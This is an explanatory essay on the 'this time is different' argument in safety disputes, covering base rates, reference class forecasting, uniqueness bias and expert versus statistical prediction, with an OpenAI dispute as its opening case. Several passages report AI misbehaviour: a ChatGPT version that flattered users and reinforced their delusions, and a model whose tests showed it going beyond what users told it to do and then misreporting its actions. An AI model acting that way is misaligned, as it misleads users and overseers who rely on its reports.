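# The "This Time Is Different" Argument in Technology Safety Disputes

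## What the argument claims and what it assumes

"This time is different" is the usual short name for a reply that proponents of a new technology give to critics who point to earlier deployments that came too soon and did harm. The proponents answer that people have since added tests, rules, reviews or monitoring (new oversight, for short), so the earlier cases are no guide to this one. Engineers, regulators and companies have had this dispute over reactors, aircraft, medicines, spacecraft and AI systems, and bankers had it over loans long before. The reply is sometimes true, but it is hard for decision-makers to assess because it sounds much the same when it is false.

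One such dispute, in autumn 2025, concerned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 14 October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow a wider range of content, eventually including erotica for verified adults. His reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), was that OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools", so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The company also told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it could not confirm.

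Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, had serious doubts. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, Adler wrote that if OpenAI believed it was ready, it should prove it, and described two earlier cases. In spring 2021, a customer's role-playing game running on OpenAI's technology was generating sexual stories that sometimes involved children. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd, and after months of debate the company banned erotic uses. In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear), although a test costs less than $10 in computing.

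OpenAI has repeatedly postponed the adult mode, so there has been no launch to settle the matter. In early September 2026 it still had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Two ways to forecast the same case

Adler argued from what had happened before, while Altman argued from what OpenAI had at the time. Forecasters call the first approach the *outside view* and the second the *inside view*. Suppose a regulator must rule on a new system and finds 40 similar past deployments, 8 of which ended in serious failure. Those 40 are the *reference class*, the past cases she uses to judge the new one, and their outcomes, good and bad, make up the record. The *base rate* is the share of the class that had the outcome she cares about, in this case 8 in 40, or 20 percent. She takes the outside view if she uses that rate to estimate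 a 20 percent chance that the new system will fail seriously. If she studies the system's design, test results and staff and arrives at 1 percent, she is taking the inside view.

The outside view needs both failures and successes to estimate how likely failure is, but critics often supply only the failures. Adler's essay, for example, lists failures without counting the OpenAI releases that went well, so it shows that failure can happen but not how likely it is.

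*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past cases broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for fair comparison, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution, without trying to predict the particular events ahead. The paper retells the story from which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew the idea. Kahneman's team, which was developing a school curriculum in Israel, guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, made a similar guess. When a colleague asked him about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman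 was struck that one person held both views of the problem, since the expert knew the record of other teams but had not thought to consult it when making his own guess.

Flyvbjerg strongly favours the outside view but acknowledges two weaknesses that matter for new technology. It can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and the right reference class is hard to choose when the technology is unfamiliar. People also use "outside view" loosely, for example to mean giving weight to other people's opinions, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes a proposal to drop both terms for that reason. The forecasting sense is the useful one in disputes over deployment.

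### Where the phrase comes from

Investors used the phrase first, as a warning. In *16 Rules for Investment Success* (1993), the fund manager John Templeton wrote that anyone who says "this time is different" when the situation is virtually a repeat of an earlier one is using some of "the most costly words" in investing. That condition is easy to overlook, but it limits his warning to false claims of difference and allows that some claims may be true.

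The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made the phrase famous through their history of financial crises. Their working paper, *This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008), observes that major defaults in a country tend to come years or decades apart, long enough for policymakers and investors to mistake the quiet for a lasting change. The opening chapter of their book, *This Time It's Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009), describes a "this-time-is-different syndrome," the firm belief that crises happen to other people, elsewhere and at other times, because we have learned from past mistakes and now have better policy. The argument included claims about oversight from the start. *Eight Centuries of Financial Folly* (The American Interest, 2009), a review of the book, offers as its political example Gordon Brown, who as Britain's finance minister repeatedly claimed to have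 created an economic framework that would end the cycle of boom and bust.

The phrase therefore implies that the claim is wrong, which goes further than the evidence in that chapter supports. Reinhart and Rogoff illustrate the syndrome with five episodes, from the lending of the 1920s to the American housing boom of the 2000s, all of which ended in a crash. These episodes can show how the claim sounds when it is wrong, but not how often people have made it and been right.

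John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, found the same pattern in nuclear power. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) sorts the ways experts, officials and journalists explained the 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant into four defences of nuclear risk assessment. Two of them make up the "this time is different" argument. The "relevance defence" holds that the failed assessment is unlike the others, and the "redemption defence" holds that the assessments had flaws but experts have now fixed them. The other two deny that the assessment failed at all, or blame people who broke the rules. Downer compares the public to Charlie Brown in the comic strip *Peanuts*, who believes each time that Lucy will not pull the football away. Engineering does normally get safer by fixing what broke, and Downer accepts that assessments improve after accidents and that all four defences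 contain some truth.

### The premises

In its full form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The past failures happened without this oversight.
2. The oversight would have stopped them.
3. The people responsible will operate it as described.
4. It opens no new route to failure of similar size.
5. So the old base rate does not apply.

Any one of the four premises can be false while the other three are true, and there are real cases of each.

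Sometimes the oversight, or something very like it, was already in place when the failure happened. After Fukushima, many commentators stressed that the plant's design dated from the 1960s, which implied that it was approved when risk assessment was cruder. Downer replies that successive regulators had reassessed this reactor type, the General Electric Mark-1, with updated criteria and declared it safe. The proponent has a stronger case on this point in the OpenAI dispute, at least for 2021, because Adler himself says that the company then lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely.

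New oversight can also target the wrong risk. Western banks lent heavily to Latin America in the 1970s, and one reason for their confidence was that a bank holding a large block of loans would have an incentive to gather information and see that borrowers spent the money well. In Reinhart and Rogoff's account, a steep rise in interest rates and a collapse in commodity prices together ruined the borrowers. Monitoring how a government spends a loan does not protect against either. OpenAI's age prediction has a similar limit. It may keep children away from erotica, but Adler's concern was the intensity of users' emotional attachment to chatbots, and one of the deaths he cites is that of a 35-year-old man, whom an age check would have let through. Adler wanted OpenAI to show whether Altman's other "new tools" would have helped such a user.

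Oversight that exists on paper may also not be carried out in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had written guidelines for severe accidents like Fukushima, but Downer reports that training in them was voluntary and that a 2011 audit found American plants had largely neglected them. More recently, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that guardrails that were supposed to be part of the product did not work as promised. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas. These failures also matter for the adult mode, because OpenAI's plan for it relied on an under-18 version as the safe default.

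Yet only days earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of another model after its tests showed that the model could go further than users told it to and then misreport its actions (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). One of the company's safeguards had stopped a release, while another did not work in the product. A general opinion of OpenAI, good or bad, would have predicted only one of those outcomes, so whether people will operate the oversight properly has to be asked about each safeguard separately.

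Last, the remedy may itself do harm. In the mid-1990s several Asian countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and investors thought this made their money safe. Reinhart and Rogoff identify those pegs as a huge weakness because they left the region exposed to a loss of confidence, which came in the summer of 1997. Similarly, lenders to Latin America in the 1970s thought bank loans were safer than the bonds that had gone into default in the 1930s. After debtor countries defaulted in the 1980s and forced the banks to reschedule, lenders decided that bonds were safer because nobody could easily renegotiate with thousands of scattered bondholders. Argentina then defaulted on more than $95 billion of debt.

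Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises concern failures that have already happened, and the next one may happen in a way that was always possible but that nobody has yet foreseen. Downer (2014), in *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, argues that claims that Fukushima's causes will not recur assume that the industry, having missed those causes, has anticipated all the others. He adds that a society cannot necessarily abolish crime just because any particular crime was avoidable.

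In the invented example, if the new oversight would have stopped all 8 failures, a rerun of the 40 deployments would show none. But a technology with a true failure rate of 7 percent would still get through 40 deployments without a failure about one time in eighteen. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence for a rate near zero, and even weaker if the designers of the oversight already knew about those 8 failures.

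### The weaker conclusion

A proponent can claim less: the base rate still applies, but it is now lower. This version survives a good deal of failure among the premises. Suppose that 6 of the 8 past failures happened without the new oversight, that it would have stopped 4 of those 6, and that operators run it properly three times in four. On average it then prevents 3 of the 8. Suppose also that it causes one new failure in every 40 deployments. The expected total is 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 in 40, or 15 percent. As a formula,

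new rate = *r* × (1 − *a* × *s* × *o*) + *n*,

where *r* is the old base rate, *a* the share of past failures that happened without the oversight, *s* the share of those that it would have stopped, *o* the share of the time that people operate it as described, and *n* the rate of failures by new routes. (The formula assumes that future failures resemble past ones, so it leaves out the routes nobody has seen.)

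All four premises are partly false in this example, but the oversight is still worth having. It would make matters worse only if it caused more than 3 new failures per 40 deployments. The strong conclusion is much harder to support. Getting from 20 percent down to the inside view's 1 percent, with no new failures, requires *a* × *s* × *o* to be 0.95, or about 98 percent for each of the three. Few proponents have evidence that good, but many do not need it, because a cut from 20 percent to 15 percent may be enough to justify going ahead if the benefits are large and the failures bearable.

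The weaker conclusion does need some measure of the improvement, and this is often missing. Downer thinks nuclear risk assessment will get better after Fukushima but that nobody can know by how much. Adler complained about a gap that a company can fill. In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on signs of suicidal thinking and psychosis among ChatGPT users, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the problem had shrunk.

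People who have to decide take one of three positions. Some would stay at or near the record's 20 percent whatever the proponent says about new oversight, partly because people tend to see their own case as less comparable with others than it is (uniqueness bias). Others would set the record aside and work from the 1 percent, because they think a fact about the new case can be decisive enough to justify ignoring the base rate (a broken-leg exception). The rest start from 20 percent and adjust it only as far as the evidence for the oversight supports.

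## The case for trusting the record

People who would stay at the record's 20 percent argue that developers say their system is different whether or not it is, so the claim should barely change anyone's estimate. This argument does not require finding fault with the new oversight. Suppose that one new system in ten is much safer than its predecessors, and that developers make this claim for 95 percent of the safer systems and 90 percent of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 95 then come with a true claim and 810 with a false one. A regulator who hears the claim should raise her estimate that the system is much safer from 10 percent to 10.5 percent.

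Everyone in this example may be sincere. Psychologists first used the term uniqueness bias for people's tendency to think themselves unusually healthy, clever or attractive. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher on large projects, later applied it to planners and managers. Some of them exaggerate how new their projects are on purpose, because new things attract funding. But *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias mainly to people honestly confusing "we have never done this" with "nobody has done this". California, for example, has never built a high-speed railway, but other places have built dozens and know what they cost.

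Kahneman's curriculum team decided to carry on even though its members knew how badly comparable teams had fared, which shows how strong the temptation to dismiss the record can be. Kahneman later wrote that the forecast based on those teams "seemed unreal" and that "we should have quit". He was already an authority on this kind of mistake, so knowing about a bias is evidently poor protection against it. Still, this is one story, and it became famous because the record turned out to be right. People would be less likely to retell a story about a team that ignored a bad record and finished on time.

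### Managers who called their projects unique

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors looked for the same pattern in a larger sample. Of the 365 organisations they contacted, 34 had written records of estimated and actual results and would share them. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects, which had cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. Each leader rated from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. The researchers compared these ratings with the projects' results, where available.

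| Outcome | Projects | Link with a higher uniqueness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | About 5 percentage points more per point on the scale (95 percent confidence interval: 1.1 to 8.7) |
| Extreme cost overrun (76 percent or more) | 167 | Predicted risk rises from 1 percent at a rating of one to 37 percent at ten |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | None found (rank correlation 0.05, p = 0.52) |
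| Benefits delivered | 38 | None found (rank correlation 0.11, p = 0.42) |

The fitted line puts a project rated one at about 6 percent under budget and a project rated ten at about 38 percent over. The lack of a link with benefits may only reflect the small sample. The lack of a link with schedules is harder to explain that way, because 108 projects is a fair number and the correlation is close to zero. If managers who think their project is unique fail to learn from others, their projects should also run late.

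Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues also checked whether the managers were right. In *The Uniqueness Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), they compared the 59 projects rated seven or higher with 6,219 others. For every one of the 59, they found a similar project in the same organisation or industry. A manager at one logistics company had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package because, he said, nobody had used it in the Czech Republic. The company already ran the package in nearly 1,000 other places.

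The researchers checked only the projects with high uniqueness ratings and found that none was actually unique. Because actual uniqueness didn't vary, the check can't quite show that perceived and actual uniqueness are "not correlated", as the article concludes. It is still striking that all 59 strong claims to uniqueness were false. If these projects are typical, fewer than about 5 percent of such claims are likely to be true.

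In the same data, only 27 percent of the leaders gave a rating of seven or more, which is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone makes the claim. If developers of ordinary systems claimed their systems were special only 27 percent of the time, the regulator in the first example should raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 28 percent when she hears the claim. But a developer seeking approval has far more to gain from the claim than a manager talking to a researcher about a finished project, so the rate in safety disputes is probably much higher.

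The check also set a low bar for similarity, since a project did not count as unique if the researchers could find another of similar scope. Proponents of a new technology often grant that there were earlier cases but point to a particular change since then, such as a new test, and finding a precedent does not refute that argument.

### Whether the belief does the damage

The link with extreme overruns (p = 0.001) is probably not due to luck. The researchers tested 36 statements, including the one about uniqueness, but if none of them were related to overruns, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of finding a link this strong.

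Timing is a more serious problem. The leaders rated their projects after they had ended, when they already knew whether they had gone over budget. Someone who has overspent by half has a reason to remember the project as unlike any other, so the overrun may have led to the high rating. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule this out. They think this unlikely, partly because highly rated projects also tended to have features such as complex processing and unknowns in the design, which an overrun would not create. But the same leaders described those features in the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected those descriptions too.

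Hard projects may also feel unusual and cost more than planned without the feeling causing the overrun. In the main analysis, none of the features linked to high ratings helped to predict extreme overruns once the researchers controlled for the rating. In one appendix model, however, unknowns in the design still did. The magazine article goes further than the working paper and says that, "from a statistical perspective", the bias caused the overruns. To test this, researchers would have to collect managers' ratings before the work starts and then wait for the results.

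Decisions about deployment usually depend on the risk of a rare accident, and this study offers little evidence that its result applies to such risks. The link it found for cost did not even hold for schedule. The nearest thing to a disaster in the data is an extreme overrun, and 16 percent of the projects had one, a far higher rate than anyone would accept for serious accidents in aviation or nuclear power. IT is also an odd field to generalise from. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 22 other types of project and found its cost risk to be uniquely high.

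A separate reason to distrust insiders about accidents, which does not depend on the survey, is that people who judge from their own experience tend to give too little weight to rare catastrophes. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each time someone uses it, about 60 percent of teams will see no accident in their first 50 uses and will have only good experiences to judge from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's managers had wildly underestimated the chance of losing a space shuttle before Challenger exploded in 1986. This is only one case, but it involves a serious accident, which is the kind of outcome at issue here.

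### How well forecasts from the record perform

Even if insiders are unreliable, the record may not be a better guide. Planners have tested whether it is, mostly on construction projects, using Flyvbjerg's procedure, called *reference class forecasting*. In its usual form, the forecaster takes the planners' estimate and adds a percentage, called an uplift, based on how far similar projects overran. For railways, the uplift is 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 68 percent for a 90 percent chance. A $1 billion estimate therefore becomes $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion.

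The method should work well where planners cannot list everything that might go wrong, because past overruns include the effects of problems nobody foresaw. Critics reply that past overruns reflect only the kinds of surprises that have already happened.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of the method. The team included researchers from both sides of a long dispute, since Chantal Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and Jeffrey Pinto with Flyvbjerg's critics. They found substantial evidence that the method is more accurate than conventional estimating, but also enough conflicting results to conclude that the question may still be unsettled.

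Some studies have supported the method. Two researchers applied it to 420 public buildings in Turkey and got more accurate cost forecasts than the conventional method gave. In a study of 23 construction projects, it beat both Monte Carlo simulation (which runs a plan many times with random variations) and a standard technique that projects the final cost from progress so far. Studies of social housing, a German railway project and a Chinese sea bridge also supported it.

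Other studies found no benefit, or a mixed one:

- In Iceland, a study of 110 transport projects found no urgent reason to switch, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
- In Denmark, a researcher who followed one very large public project over several years concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimates. He thought that politics shaped the corrected figures as much as the original ones.
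- For the dismantling of nine American nuclear plants, conventional methods sometimes did better at moderate levels of confidence, while the record tended to do better at higher levels of risk.
- For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.
- At an Australian transport agency, pricing each risk separately could be more accurate than a partial version of the method, although the sample was small.

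The Icelandic result makes sense if the method corrects a bias, since good forecasts leave little to correct. It also means that a developer with a long run of accurate forecasts can fairly argue that it should be trusted more than the average developer. The Danish result is more worrying, because a regulator under political pressure might handle the record no better than it handles the developer's own figures.

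Much of the favourable evidence is also thin. Several of the studies cover a single project, and one compares forecasts from the record for British projects with simulations for American ones, so some of the difference may be due to the countries. Some of the best results come from hybrid methods that combine the record with details of the case. A single project is weak evidence for or against a forecast stated as a probability. Critics have pointed to Edinburgh's tram line, which cost more than a reference class forecast had allowed. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the forecast gave an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, so one in five such projects should exceed it, and that the planners later abandoned the method. For the same reason, a single bridge that came in close to its forecast tells us very little about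 whether the method works.

Planners can also game an uplift by lowering their estimate if they know that someone will add 40 percent to it. The regulator's figure of 8 failures in 40 deployments is harder to game this way because it is not based on anything the developer supplies, though the developer can still argue about which cases belong among the 40.

Almost all of this research concerns costs and schedules. A 2017 review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method outside engineering projects. The case for using the method to forecast accidents therefore rests on analogy and the general logic of base rates.

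### When there is no direct precedent

Supporters of the record say it is useful even for something new. In 2004 a Swedish official was deciding how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors, which no country had yet done for a whole fleet. He asked Flyvbjerg, who said he had no data and could not help. But the official had noticed that his consultants' report put the cost risk lower than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads and railways. This made no sense to him, because people had been building roads for centuries and had hardly ever dismantled a reactor. He proposed treating the transport figures as a minimum and adjusting them as experience accumulated, and Sweden adopted the idea.

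This is a modest use of the record, and it applies easily to safety. If a developer's assessment makes an unfamiliar system look safer than a mature one that does a similar job, the developer should have to explain why. Fusion engineers go further. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how leading institutions adjust their estimates using overruns on other kinds of large project, although nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. It calls this the only pragmatic option with a basis in data, but notes that risks may not follow the same pattern in different fields. Nobody will know how well the method works until a few plants have been built.

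### Bias or error

Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others dispute the assumption behind the argument so far, that insiders get their forecasts wrong because they are biased. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era*, attacked a 2002 paper in which Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had blamed underestimated costs on delusion and deception. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they instead attribute overruns to "changes in scope and definition" between a project's inception and completion. On this view, a railway goes over budget largely because the builders end up building something different from what the planners priced.

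Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that honest mistakes should leave projects under budget about as often as over, but 86 percent of the transport projects in their data went over. Love's earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95 percent. They agreed that scope changes and complexity drive up costs, but said that planners know this from experience and keep underestimating it, so the underestimation is the root cause. They also cited admissions from planners, one of whom told interviewers that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

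The critics did not concede. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) said in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for bias rested on "methodological artifacts". Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) argued against the bias explanation in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, using a Hong Kong authority's records of budgets, estimates and final accounts. Some of the critics have since moved towards a compromise. Ika, Pinto and Love (2022) argue in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy* that bias and error together explain poor results better than either does alone.

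The 86 percent figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because selection can produce the same pattern. For example, three rival proposals might each cost $100 million, with honest estimates equally likely to be $90 million or $110 million. A government that picks the lowest estimate will pick one of $90 million unless all three are high, which happens one time in eight. Seven out of eight approved projects will go over budget, although nobody was biased. Something similar could happen with new technologies if the ones that reach the market are those whose risk assessments happened to be low. Selection does not explain the planners' confessions, however, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

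A decision-maker can use the record without fully settling why forecasts fail. Bias, complexity and selection all affect the outcomes of past cases, so the record already accounts for them as long as they affect the new case to a similar degree. The cause matters most when a developer offers more information. If forecasts fail for lack of information, better tests should make them more accurate, which justifies some departure from the base rate for a developer who has run such tests. If they fail because of bias, more detail from the same people will not help much.

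Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that estimates become more reliable as information comes in. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this view to believing that one can beat a casino by studying how gambling works. The Turkish building data partly support both sides. In one analysis, forecasts based on the record were the most accurate before the design stage, but other statistical methods were more accurate once the design was complete. In another, the planners' detailed estimates were no more accurate than rough ones based on cost per unit of floor area.

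## The case for setting the record aside

People who would set the record aside can accept that past overruns are a good guide to the cost of the next railway. They argue that a base rate predicts only while the process that produced it continues, and that a reform can change the process by removing a known cause of failure. Suppose the regulator with 8 serious failures in 40 past deployments learns that investigators traced 7 of the 8 to fires in one type of battery, and that the new system has no battery. It would be odd for her to keep estimating a 20 percent chance of failure, since most of that figure comes from a hazard the new system doesn't have.

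Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, offers a test for when the record is enough. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) compares forecasting to drawing balls from a barrel. Earlier draws are a good guide to the next one if there were many of them and the barrel is still the same. He accepts that homework passes this test. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they gave the right answer, one day before. Yudkowsky would offer to bet against a student with that history who said this time would be different. But if a reform removes the main cause of failure, the barrel is no longer the same, and past failures are no longer a good guide to what will happen next.

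This claim is narrower than "every case is unique", which would rule out learning from any past case. Some doctors in the 1950s rejected medical statistics because every patient is different. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's reply that, if so, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either. An engineer who expects no battery fires in a system without a battery also relies on past cases, but of batteries catching fire rather than of earlier deployments.

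### Professor Glotz's broken leg

The classic example of a good reason to ignore a base rate comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist. His 1954 book compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert judges each case, with "statistical" prediction, which uses a formula or a table of past outcomes. In the example, which Recht retells, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this would be right to put the chance near zero.

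The example is compelling because everyone knows how a broken leg keeps people at home, the effect is large, and a visitor can check the fact without relying on what the professor says about his plans. To lower the estimate from 90 percent to 1 percent, a fact has to be about 900 times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on the Fridays when he goes out. The regulator can go from 20 percent to 1 percent with much weaker evidence, a fact about 25 times as common among systems that succeed as among systems that fail. A developer's assurance is far too weak for that, but the missing battery might be enough.

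Meehl drew a warning from the same example. He accepted that an expert might notice things a table leaves out, but he thought somebody should then count how often the expert was right, so "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician says "This one is different", the obvious response is to check how often that clinician's past claims of this kind were right, and to ignore such claims if they have done worse than the table.

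Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but thinks the contest between experts and statistics favors statistics almost by definition. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average accuracy, the best strategy is to apply the rule that fits past averages. That holds only if the future resembles the past, which a proponent of new oversight denies. Rules do become outdated, and some medical risk assessments stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within a few years. But Recht also points out that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the expert can't predict them any better than the actuary can. A proponent who shows that the record no longer applies therefore still needs evidence for the low estimate that replaces it.

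### "Outside view" as a way to end an argument

Some critics object less to base rates than to the way people invoke them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, proposes dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view". His *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists methods he has heard people call the outside view. They include extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, nudging an estimate to correct for a supposed bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only 20 percent of uses of the term involve a reference class. That figure is weak evidence because it rests on his memory of conversations, but the list is enough to support his point that people cite the experimental support for reference classes to justify methods nobody has tested in the same way.

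Kokotajlo says he loves real reference classes, but he distinguishes them from analogies, which involve fewer cases and a looser resemblance. By that standard, a critic who names two or three disasters is drawing an analogy. It may be a good one, but calling it the outside view makes it sound better supported than it is.

Yudkowsky's complaint is that people say "Outside view!" to stop others from giving further reasons. His example is a dispute about what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves:

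- One contributor to the forum LessWrong put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had come true 0 percent of the time.
- The economist Robin Hanson put it in a class with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He projected from their growth rates that the economy would start to double every one or two weeks.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which any forecast of business as usual would have looked foolish.

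People can compare a new technology with different sets of past cases, or reference classes, and whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that their class was the right one. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and suspects that people pick the class to suit a conclusion they have already reached. He prefers to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be vague.

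Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had gone on answering Yudkowsky's arguments for years. He thought the real issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were. In his view, forecasts from the record tend to use surface features that have proved useful before, while causal stories tend to use longer chains of inference. Another commenter added that it is fair to expect a certain kind of argument to be weak, as long as one still listens to it. That seems right, and a careful regulator would treat a developer's claim to be different the same way, expecting it to be wrong because uniqueness bias is so common but still reading the test results.

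Yudkowsky (2005) had earlier set a much stricter condition in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, writing that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each case comes separately from the same unchanging source. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing contained no such condition. It would rule out most uses of the record, including sensible ones such as Sweden's use of transport overruns for its reactors. The criticism applies most to critics who have a label and a few stories, and very little to a regulator who has counted 40 comparable deployments.

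### Whether experts recognise real exceptions

If experts are good at spotting broken legs, they should sometimes beat formulas, particularly when they have more information than the formula uses. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarise 136 studies that compared the two on predictions about health and behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. They counted a win only where the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent accuracy. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 percent.

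In most of these studies the experts had all the information that went into the formula, and more. In one early study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page personal record and several extra test results. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which experts reliably did better, but the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

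These results count against expert judgment in general, but they are weaker evidence about whether experts can recognise broken legs, because real broken legs are rare. An expert who followed the formula in 98 cases out of 100 and correctly overruled it in the other two would gain two percentage points in accuracy. Grove and Meehl would have counted that as a tie, even though the expert was right both times. To find out whether experts recognise exceptions, researchers have to give them the formula's answer and check whether they are right when they depart from it.

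*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which experts used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis. They received a simple rule that was right about 70 percent of the time, and they could overrule it. Their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Because there were only two possible answers, the experts must have seen too many exceptions, overruling the rule more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

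In a similar experiment, people had to pick the winners of a baseball award after learning that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule of picking that player less often. On average, neither group matched the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following it. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few settings. Neither experiment involved a physical mechanism like a broken leg, so they are better evidence about hunches than about engineering.

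Experts may see too many exceptions because they look for special features only in the case before them. Robyn Dawes tested something close to this at the University of Oregon, where his psychology department had begun to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores. Without telling his colleagues, he passed on to them any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that the scores did not reflect. None was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants above the cut-off had comparable strengths. A regulator can make the same mistake about a new safeguard, taking it as a reason for confidence until she goes through the 8 systems that failed and finds that several had something much like it.

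Experts have sometimes predicted better than statistical models when they knew more. In one study of intensive care, a doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version of the system then outperformed such judgments at predicting which patients would survive until they left hospital. If experts think that a factor matters, or that the situation has changed, Dawes and colleagues recommend that statisticians add it to the model and see whether predictions improve. For a reform, statisticians would record whether each case came before or after it and test whether the old predictors still work.

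Updating a base rate as new cases arrive is a fair answer to the complaint that base rates cannot cope with change, but it requires cases from after the change. If the old failure rate was 20 percent, 14 deployments in a row without a failure would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen, since an unchanged rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. If the old rate was 1 percent, meeting the same standard would take 299 deployments in a row without a failure. A regulator ruling on the first system built under new oversight has no such cases, and so has to judge whether the way the oversight is supposed to reduce failures would work.

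### What sales forecasters do with good reasons

The largest body of evidence on overruling a statistical forecast comes from companies that sell goods. Software predicts next month's sales of each product from past sales, and planners change the figure if they know of something the forecast leaves out, such as a coming promotion. Each change is a claim that this month is different, and the company soon finds out whether it was true.

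In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Changes that lowered the forecast usually helped, especially large ones, while changes that raised it were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to cues with little or no bearing on sales. However, a statistical correction for the planners' habitual bias improved their adjusted forecasts.

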